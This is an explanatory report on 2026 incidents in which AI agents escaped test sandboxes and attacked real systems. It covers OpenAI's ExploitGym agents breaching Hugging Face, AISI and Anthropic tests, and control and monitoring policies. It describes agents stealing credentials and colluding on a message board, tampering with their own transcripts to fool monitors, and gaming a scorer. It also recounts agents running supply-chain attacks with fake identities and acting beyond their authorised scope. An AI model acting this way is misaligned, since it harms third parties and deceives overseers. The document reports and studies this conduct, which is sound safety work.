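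A recording can't show how an agent would have responded to a denial. In the sample from ordinary Codex use, the agent often found a safer alternative, but a very persistent model with an impossible task might keep trying dangerous ones. However, denying an early action could have prevented many later actions that depended on it, so Auto-review might have stopped an attack without recognising every step.

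This result can't simply be combined with the hundredfold reduction, because the recorded agents acted without the production system prompt. A model that still attacks outside systems when given that prompt may do so in ways that are harder for a reviewer to recognise.

OpenAI's tests also found that its production classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. This is limited evidence that they would catch misconduct, because models in ExploitGym are told to write exploits, and a classifier can flag that as hacking without detecting that an agent has left its sandbox. In a product, the classifier might have prevented the July incident by blocking the test itself, but it probably would not have blocked the spreadsheet task that led an agent to attack a package server in May.

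The company also tested its new monitoring on the recorded incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff would have had time to act, but they might still have made the wrong decision. In late June, responders had linked suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents but advised that the run didn't need to stop.

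Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when a model in training used a configuration fault to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run after about two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Monitoring worked as intended, but it didn't prevent the model from getting online.

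### Different protections at each stage

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy covering the whole period from training to public release. OpenAI's September guidelines had covered only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The new policy combines four types of protection: the model's own alignment, isolation from other systems, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a human response. How much OpenAI relies on each depends on where and how people use the model.

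| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and research in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work outside those environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞 reports that this is because models may not have completed their safety training or review, training produces far more actions than people can check individually, and research can involve much larger groups of agents than public use. For example, OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

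OpenAI trains frontier models without a live internet connection and puts several barriers between their code and outside systems. It monitors all the models' output and has built a central control that can stop a research model within 35 seconds of an order. The control removes a possible delay after staff decide to stop a run, but they still need time to understand an alert.

Isolating a model limits the damage it can do but doesn't necessarily change what it attempts. If a research model never reaches an outside server, the barriers may have blocked it, or it may not have tried. Only the record of its actions can show which happened.

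Internal deployment removes much of the isolation because staff need the model for real work. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily staff can monitor it. OpenAI then adds cyber and biological misuse classifiers, configured as in the public product, and normally requires auto-review for employees who use Codex. It continues to monitor all use of frontier models, especially for data leaving the company without permission.

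A model available only to staff can have nearly the same safeguards as a public assistant. Another internal model, still in training, may have no production classifiers and a much simpler prompt. Reports about the behaviour of "internal models" are hard to interpret unless they describe the safeguards and prompt in place.

Public release brings many more users, some of whom will deliberately try to cause harm. Before release, OpenAI runs further safety tests, including external tests of its most capable models, and reviews alerts from internal use. After release, people and AI agents investigate activity across accounts to find misuse or misbehaviour that the immediate safeguards missed.

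Moving from one stage to the next requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring stronger evidence of alignment during training slows releases. The policy commits the company to more checks than the July models received, but it doesn't set a maximum rate of misconduct for a model to advance.

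## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face differed from ChatGPT in several ways. They ran without the classifiers or prompts used in production, most came from a prototype that OpenAI had trained to persist, and many had tasks that no model has solved. Any of these differences could help explain what the agents did, though the effects of some are easier to isolate from the evidence than others.

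### From a hacking test to a real intrusion

ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The agents were told that they could use only the specified flaw and that any other route would count as a failure.

OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. Because all the agents shared this service, it gave them a way out of their sandboxes and a way to find one another.

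The chronology below draws on OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research group that tests AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7–8 July | OpenAI starts the ExploitGym runs. Within hours, agents reach the public internet and begin leaving one another messages in the package store. |
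| 9 July | Agents take over a test environment that another organisation runs on Modal, a cloud service. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them. |
| 11 July | Agents read secrets from a Hugging Face server in the early morning and run their own commands on one by the afternoon. |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. Many other agents stop at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't establish. |
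| 13 July | Agents download private source code. Hugging Face shuts them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about later agent activity leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its own agents to the intrusion. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

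### What each model did

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, using several models. METR traced nearly all of the attack to two of them.

| | Internal prototype | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Available to the public | No | Yes |
| Transcripts mentioning the main message board, 7–13 July | 1,074 | 122 |
| Approximate share of the agents in the attack | 95% | 5% |
| Part in the intrusion | Found the main route in and expanded the agents' access | Repeated one attack on another server and took small amounts of private data |

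Sol's agents mostly followed routes that the prototype had opened. One reproduced an existing attack and ran code on a different Hugging Face server, but the server denied its attempts to get further. Another used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. A third copied some private rows into a public dataset.

It isn't clear how much OpenAI had changed Sol for the test. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that all the models had reduced cyber refusals. METR says only that Sol's cyber classifiers were off and that it was not a helpful-only model. OpenAI's later report describes Sol as running "without classifiers and with reduced safeguards". If only those settings differed, Sol had the same weights as the public product.

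The published figures don't show how likely each model was to misbehave, because neither OpenAI nor METR gives the number of agents OpenAI launched with each model. If OpenAI launched 20 times as many prototype agents as Sol agents, the prototype could account for 95% of the attackers without being more likely to attack.

By a rougher comparison, among agents that reached the message board, the prototype's were about twice as likely as Sol's to join the attack. About 700 agents joined. Sol's 5% share is about 35 agents, or 29% of its 122 transcripts, and the prototype's 95% share is about 665, or 62% of its 1,074.

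This estimate is fragile, because METR rounds the shares and doesn't explain how it calculated them. The two groups may also have had different tasks, starting times and budgets. METR makes no other direct comparison of the two models' behaviour.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands" of agents in the evaluation, which implies at least 20,000, so at most about 6% of them used the board.

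METR found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how their work would be scored. OpenAI had first said that they wanted test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they already had answers to submit. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They hoped that Hugging Face held records showing how that scorer worked.

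OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had on the first night. Much of what they did afterwards was an attempt to deceive a nonexistent scorer.

METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely, and it notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's original explanation is therefore incomplete rather than wrong.

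The agents often recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the test.

One agent noticed that another agent had probably uploaded harmful datasets to Hugging Face, described this as malicious activity and declined to take part.

Other agents set odder limits. One kept using stolen credentials but wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Another considered emailing a dataset's owner from a hacked account to ask for access, and proposed it to the board. A fellow agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. These agents still recognised that some actions were off limits, but this seldom stopped them from taking part in the attack.

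None of the agents warned a person. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of those agents decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it.

The agents also tampered with their own transcripts. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, an agent arranged for a tool to return false results. The examples METR found were small and obvious tests, but it acknowledges that more skilful tampering would be harder to spot. Agents also tried to erase earlier parts of their transcripts, apparently without success.

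METR found these false results in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied, although OpenAI says the tampering it saw didn't affect its logs. These statements could both be true, because the agent had already corrupted the tool and the logs may have accurately recorded what the tool returned. A monitor reading such a log would still see a false account of what the agent had run.

Like OpenAI, METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people. In one of the clearest cases, an agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it routine diagnostics.

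### The limits of the investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They asked for more, and by the third visit they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board.

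Many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Sol overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but say they might not have noticed.

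These problems matter more for claims about why an agent joined the attack, which depend heavily on Sol's judgement, than for counts of messages on the board, which require little of it.

The terms of access are also open to criticism. The seven questions OpenAI agreed with the investigators did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, and it allowed the report no more than 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, it also removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype, and those details bear directly on what caused the incident.

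The investigators couldn't run the prototype themselves because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that some drafting and editing decisions were affected by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

Cotra and her colleagues stand by their conclusions. They say OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to them, and they call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. They also say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than they would be with a simpler one they could examine by hand.

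The investigators seem to have had unusually generous access, and they used it to correct OpenAI's account of the motive. But a company that chooses the scope of an investigation and controls what is published can still keep outsiders away from the most awkward questions. The report is much stronger on what the agents did than on why the prototype was inclined to do it.

### Separating the possible causes

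All the agents in the July runs operated without production classifiers, so there is no comparison with agents that had them. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack.

That shows how OpenAI could have prevented the incident, but not why the agents left their assigned task. OpenAI had authorised them to attack the test software, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Most of the other agents in the evaluation lacked the same protections and never joined the board. Reduced refusals made the test possible, but they can't explain why only some agents went on to the intrusion.

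The two main models are similar in size, but the one OpenAI trained to be highly persistent did most of the damage. OpenAI also found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and often turned to forbidden methods as they kept trying.

But OpenAI had also trained the prototype, unlike Sol, during a period when agents were already using the package store to exchange messages and reach the internet, and training had rewarded some similar misconduct. The prototype may have returned to a method it had learned, instead of discovering one through persistence. Comparing the two models can't distinguish between these explanations.

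Models didn't need the prototype's particular training to join in, since Sol took part without it. Persistence may still have mattered, because Sol could also be a persistent model.

**Impossible tasks.** The evidence is stronger here, because agents in the same evaluation had different tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Allowing for the size of each group, the ratio is

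(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

If OpenAI ran solved and unsolved tasks equally often, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear on the board.

An unsolved task may be possible but too hard for current models. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved with the intended flaw, more than the 22% that OpenAI's models have never solved. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent got its flag, so agents may have solved some tasks without the intended flaw.

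Some of the 47-fold difference may also reflect longer exposure to the package store rather than a greater willingness to cheat, because an agent with an impossible task keeps looking around after one that solves its task has finished.

The agents' reasoning also supports a direct effect. The agent that started the main board concluded that its assigned flaw could never reveal the flag, then posted a request for ideas. Many others reached the same conclusion about their own tasks and began working together on ways to fool the scorer.

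Long reasoning budgets are one possible cause. OpenAI deliberately varied how much reasoning the agents could do, and agents that could work longer were more likely to probe their sandboxes and join the board. OpenAI varied this factor more directly during the runs than any other possible cause.

More time would raise participation even if the model's behaviour never changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 1% chance of finding and joining the board in each hour of work. The chance that it has joined after n hours is

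1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives about 10% after 10 hours and 52% after 72. An agent might also become more willing to break rules as its honest attempts fail, which would make the increase steeper. To tell the two apart, OpenAI would need to publish how often agents joined per hour of work and whether that rate rose during the run.

Once the attack on Hugging Face began to work, participation spread quickly. METR looked at 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

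Contact also let the agents do things none could have done alone. An agent normally can't learn how its work is scored, because it stops running once it submits. Some agents arranged for messages to reach the board after their submission, so that the rest could learn from the scoring process. Other agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their chances of passing.

Redwood's description of the agents as score-seeking doesn't easily explain these sacrifices, since an agent that cared only about its own score had little reason to help. But many of the volunteers thought they had already lost. One agent wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," before agreeing to end its run early. Others described their actions as altruistic. The prototype's training in teamwork may have contributed, though METR's investigation didn't cover that.

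The 90% figure doesn't show what the same agents would have done alone. They had already chosen to stay on a board where most of the discussion was about cheating, so they weren't typical of the whole evaluation. Agents had tried to break out of their sandboxes in May, before any board existed. Contact between agents is therefore a better explanation for the scale of the July attack than for the first attempts to get out.

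None of the agents had the instructions or harness of a public product, so the July runs can't show what difference these would have made. The only evidence of their effect is the hundredfold reduction OpenAI measured later.

In the July runs, task difficulty and reasoning budgets varied between agents, while the missing classifiers and prompt were the same for all of them. The model also varied, but its training history varied with it, and its tasks and budgets may have too. Contact depended partly on what the agents chose to do.

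OpenAI could partly answer this question from its existing records, without another risky experiment. It could publish how many agents it launched with each model, their tasks and budgets, and how many of each model's agents joined the board. Comparing Sol and prototype agents that had the same unsolved tasks and the same budgets would show whether the prototype was more likely to join, but not which part of its training was responsible.

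### How far the case applies to public products

OpenAI maintains that the test settings don't reflect its production environments. It describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The later experiment with the production prompt and harness supports the first claim.

The incident can't be attributed only to a single unusual prototype, because Sol, a model the public was already using, also took part. Its agents ran code on Hugging Face's systems and took private data. However, Sol supplied only about one in 20 of the attackers, and its agents mostly copied what others had done. Its involvement shows that a public model can behave this way when its usual protections are missing, but can't be used to estimate how often it would do so with them in place.

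The word "unexpected" is harder to defend, because OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour before. Agents posted their first message in the package store on 12 May. The next day, one used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a missing file. On 26 May, agents in a separate research project used other people's credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and getting online without permission.

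On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the package store. It rebuilt the store, blocked the routes they had used, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't understood the significance of the message board. The company accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

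These warnings all came from research runs, so they aren't evidence that ChatGPT or Codex behaves the same way. But they do make the July incident look less like a coincidence. The agent that attacked the package store in May was stuck on a spreadsheet, and the first message on 12 May was a request for a file that another task had left out. Neither agent was taking a hacking test. Missing files and dead links are common in ordinary work too, so agents in public products will meet tasks they can't complete as instructed.

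## Released models tested with their safeguards off

Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a prototype that the public couldn't use. In the following weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside testers disclosed attacks on real systems by finished models, including some already available to customers. Testers had switched off some of the protections around these models but left the weights unchanged. Claude Mythos 5, for example, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.

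If a test uses the released model's weights, the model's misconduct can't come from experimental training that the public version never had. But the test still differs from public use because the safeguards are off and because the model is given a hacking task, with its own instructions and a long running time. If the safeguards and the task both differ, the test can't show which difference mattered.

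In most of these tests, the models apparently kept their trained refusals even with safeguards off. OpenAI describes its protection against cyber abuse as layered, with refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it and later detection of misuse. Switching off the classifiers leaves the trained refusals in place. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disabled the developers' classifiers for its summer test, but AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the models as having alignment training, so their refusals were presumably intact. Anthropic says its models ran without the cyber safeguards that it ships with released models, and it gives classifiers as examples of those safeguards. OpenAI (2026) says only that safeguards were reduced in tests by Irregular, a security company.

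Normal refusals wouldn't have prevented these tests from starting, because breaking into a practice network with its owner's permission is a legitimate request, and the agents accepted it. The tests are more informative about whether a model stays within the exercise once it has begun.

### AISI's test on the open internet

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Over 122 runs, it asked seven models to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but didn't cover how the agents could use the internet.

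Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It proposed a malicious change to an open-source project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task, then used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

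Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. The rate is an average over seven models, so it depends on how many times AISI ran each one.

AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5, across nine runs, and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, both from a single run. These counts don't measure how often each model misbehaves, because a model tested in more runs has more opportunities to misbehave, and one agent can take several actions.

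| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |

If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally likely to misbehave, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. But that calculation, like the intervals in the table, wrongly treats the runs as independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Sol's one bad run used a credential that another company's agent had left in public, so Sol might have had no bad runs if Mythos 5 hadn't been in the same test. The nine Mythos runs may also reflect fewer than nine separate decisions to leave the exercise. The two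 models probably did differ, but the test can't show by how much.

In some runs, a mistake in AISI's prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This resembles the Hugging Face case, where agents with unsolved tasks were far more likely to appear on the message board. The mistake doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents in some other runs misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

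Agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and no classifiers, which Willison (2026) finds "entirely unsurprising". Those settings made the attacks possible, but they can't be the whole cause, because agents in 112 of the 122 runs didn't attack real targets and five of the seven models never did.

AISI might have expected some rule-breaking, because on 21 July, four days before the incident began, it had published a post about finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It did not anticipate that agents would try to deceive real people. AISI also acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models became more capable.

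### Repeating the attack in a simulation

In September, AISI published a test of a similar attack that could harm nobody because everything the agents reached was simulated. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with its cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs ended in a completed supply-chain attack. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never completed one.

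If each model had 48 runs, the percentages would fit 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. The 95% confidence intervals would then be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. GPT-5.5's result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

Completing an attack takes both willingness and skill:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Astra and Sol could have been equally inclined to attack and still produced almost exactly the results AISI found. For example, using invented numbers, each could have attempted an attack in 40% of runs, with Astra succeeding in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it stayed within the rules or because it lacked the skill. But AISI says that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in general at a higher rate than the two older models, which suggests that skill in completing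 attacks isn't the only difference. That activity included creating fake identities and using them to argue against accurate security reviews.

AISI then tightened the wording of the task to permit attacks only on a named set of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so unclear instructions can't account for every attack. "Occasionally" suggests an improvement but doesn't show how large it was.

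Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval and went ahead, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a product, a person or a reviewing agent could have said no, so the simulation may overstate how often Astra would finish such an attack under supervision, though asking helps only if the model waits for a real answer.

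AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. This could raise the rate if a model thinks nobody can be hurt, or lower it if the model thinks someone is watching. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

These results appear to conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra is better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, based partly on a simulation that it says draws on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. The findings could both be right, because OpenAI's simulation reflects the work its own staff give Codex, while AISI built its test around a known failure. A model can improve across a broad range of work and still do worse than its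 predecessor in one dangerous situation, especially if it has also become better at carrying out attacks.

### Exercises that reached the internet by mistake

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access. In August it identified a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

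The same outside partner had built all the tests. Each prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and eventually succeeded. PyPI removed the package within the hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One company leaked its credentials in the process, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database.

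Opus 4.7 attacked its intended target, a fictional company, for most of its run without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked the real company's web application in four runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into third-party accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real.

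The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable, so it could not complete its task. The model recognised this and tried to stop and report failure, which was the most sensible option, but an error in the harness prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

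The OpenAI incident at Irregular closely resembles the one with Opus 4.7. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but another configuration error had connected them. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and an OpenAI model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for operating it. Irregular has reported related incidents involving other companies' models in the same testing environment, so the two cases may share a cause. OpenAI doesn't name the model, so it's impossible to say whether its weights were public.

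### What made the models stop

Anthropic at first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation, and the company accepted that they believed this. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Its later assessment identifies biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

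Part of the evidence that Mythos 5 was biased comes from comparing the model with itself. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It could tell what the evidence meant but rarely did so once it was pursuing a plan.

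Anthropic also returned to earlier points in the transcripts, changed what the model saw and let it continue. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it was real, but no less likely to proceed. When a line of output explicitly stated that the machine was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original way of publishing the package. In 22% of those replays, it then looked for a simulated way to publish it.

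Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. In unmodified replays, it continued to interact with the company's systems about 69% of the time, and adding evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate (67%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was limited to reading. An explicit prohibition from the user reduced it to zero.

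The two models needed different corrections. Opus 4.7 mostly lacked a clear statement of what it was allowed to do, and it generally obeyed when given one. Mythos 5 needed the facts stated so plainly that it couldn't explain them away.

The internal research model looks like the best behaved of the three, but Anthropic's replays suggest that this was partly luck. When the company restarted the model from the point where it had backed off, the model backed off again in only about 5.5% of attempts, so a single transcript, good or bad, is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

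Anthropic says that Claude never coordinated with other agents or tried to hide its actions in these four incidents. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, however, agents left accounts for one another and one tried to disguise its malicious change. Anthropic's assessment leaves out the AISI incident, which the company plans to examine separately, so its description of the misconduct as narrow applies only to the four incidents, not to Mythos 5's behaviour in general.

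Sol's misconduct in AISI's test was milder than Mythos 5's. It registered accounts with outside services and exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, but the setup didn't work and Sol didn't try to deceive anyone. At Hugging Face, too, Sol's agents had mostly used access that others had opened. In the September simulation, however, Sol sometimes completed a supply-chain attack.

Newer Claude models appear to do better. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not apply to a real network.

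### Whether ordinary use is different

OpenAI says that the conditions in both outside tests "did not reflect ordinary deployment". Anthropic considers the misconduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says its production safeguards would provide another layer of defence. AISI largely agrees, saying that its settings don't represent how the public uses these models and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

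A wider search by Anthropic supports the claim that such attacks are rare. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found no other case as severe as the four it already knew about. Mythos 5's 20.9% in AISI's test is therefore a poor guide to how often Claude models misbehave in general. But the transcripts Anthropic lists come from research and training, so they don't directly measure how the models behave with customers.

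Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that the missing safeguards would have helped. The company found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. The classifiers that review an agent's actions in Claude Code, its coding product, would have blocked two. As with OpenAI's classifiers, though, the cyber classifiers might have blocked the whole exercise.

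Another of Anthropic's protections, a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, did worse. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude wrongly that the environment was simulated, and the same bias had led the model astray.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that the effect of an instruction can fade quickly, which may limit how well a product's system prompt keeps an agent within bounds. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 just before it acted which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Researchers inserted these reminders into transcripts near points where the model had taken harmful actions, so a prompt at the start of a task might work better by preventing the first step toward them. Even so, the incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, and a short test of a system prompt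 wouldn't show how well it holds up over that time.

The size of the combined effect is uncertain. If the hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured for its production harness and prompt applied to Mythos 5 in AISI's test, the rate would fall from about 21% to 0.2%. OpenAI measured that reduction on its own model in a different test, so it cannot be assumed to apply here, and the calculation only illustrates how much the result depends on it.

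The tendency behind the incidents isn't limited to hacking exercises, though Anthropic reasonably points out that ordinary users don't ask for cyberattacks. The company also tested its models in a variety of contexts on tasks they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 was again the most likely to cross the boundary.

The developers' reply is weakest for customers who get these models with lighter safeguards. Approved security teams routinely ask Mythos to attack systems as part of their job. They may set clearer limits than the tests did, and a person may be watching, but they can't rely on the classifiers that would have blocked the July incidents.

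## When capability results carry over

The July incidents were mostly about what models chose to do, but developers also want to know what a deployed assistant could do for someone who got past its refusals. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the AI safety research group FAR.AI, lists jailbreaks, fine-tuning and access to weights that never had safety training as ways this can happen. It argues that companies can't prepare for such failures unless they know what the model can do without its protections. Developers usually find this out by testing a helpful-only version.

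### What refusals do to a score

A simple formula treats a model's score on a test as the product of three numbers:

S = A × (1 − r) × e

A is the model's true ability, the share of tasks it would solve if it tried its best on all of them. The model refuses a share r of the tasks, and its effort e is the fraction of its ability that it uses on the rest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that true ability is 60%. The deployed model refuses half the tasks and attempts the others at full effort, so it scores 0.60 × 0.50 × 1, or 30%. The helpful-only version refuses 5% and attempts the rest at 90% effort, so it scores 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 51%. This is much closer to the true 60%, but still about nine points too low.

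The formula assumes that refusals fall evenly on tasks the model could solve and tasks it couldn't. A real model may refuse the most dangerous tasks, and those may also be the hardest. Without that assumption, a tester who considers only refusals can say that ability lies between S and S + r. It is S if the model would have failed every task it refused, and S + r if it would have solved them all. The range is 30% to 80% for the deployed model and 51% to 56% for the helpful-only version.

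The narrower range is far more useful, but it excludes the true figure of 60%. Testers can count refusals by reading the answers, but reduced effort is harder to detect because a careless or deliberately wrong answer can look like a lack of ability. It is therefore safer to treat a helpful-only model's score as a minimum than as an estimate of its ability.

### Several versions of one model

Ability and refusals both change during training, so Anthropic tests snapshots, which are copies of the weights saved at different points. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it tested several helpful-only snapshots, several safety-trained ones and the final release candidate. It did something similar for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic bases its final risk judgement on the release candidate's capabilities and the trend across earlier snapshots.

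In tests where refusals had lowered Mythos 5.1's results, including automated tests about known biological weapons, several scores came from a helpful-only snapshot. The automated tests about novel weapons used the final model. Their tasks, such as designing RNA sequences, look more like ordinary research and presumably provoke fewer refusals.

Anthropic states in the system card's summary of findings that all the evaluations ran on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but its description of the biology tests a few pages later contradicts this.

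Leftover refusals matter less when a model passes a danger threshold, because they can only lower its score. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable.

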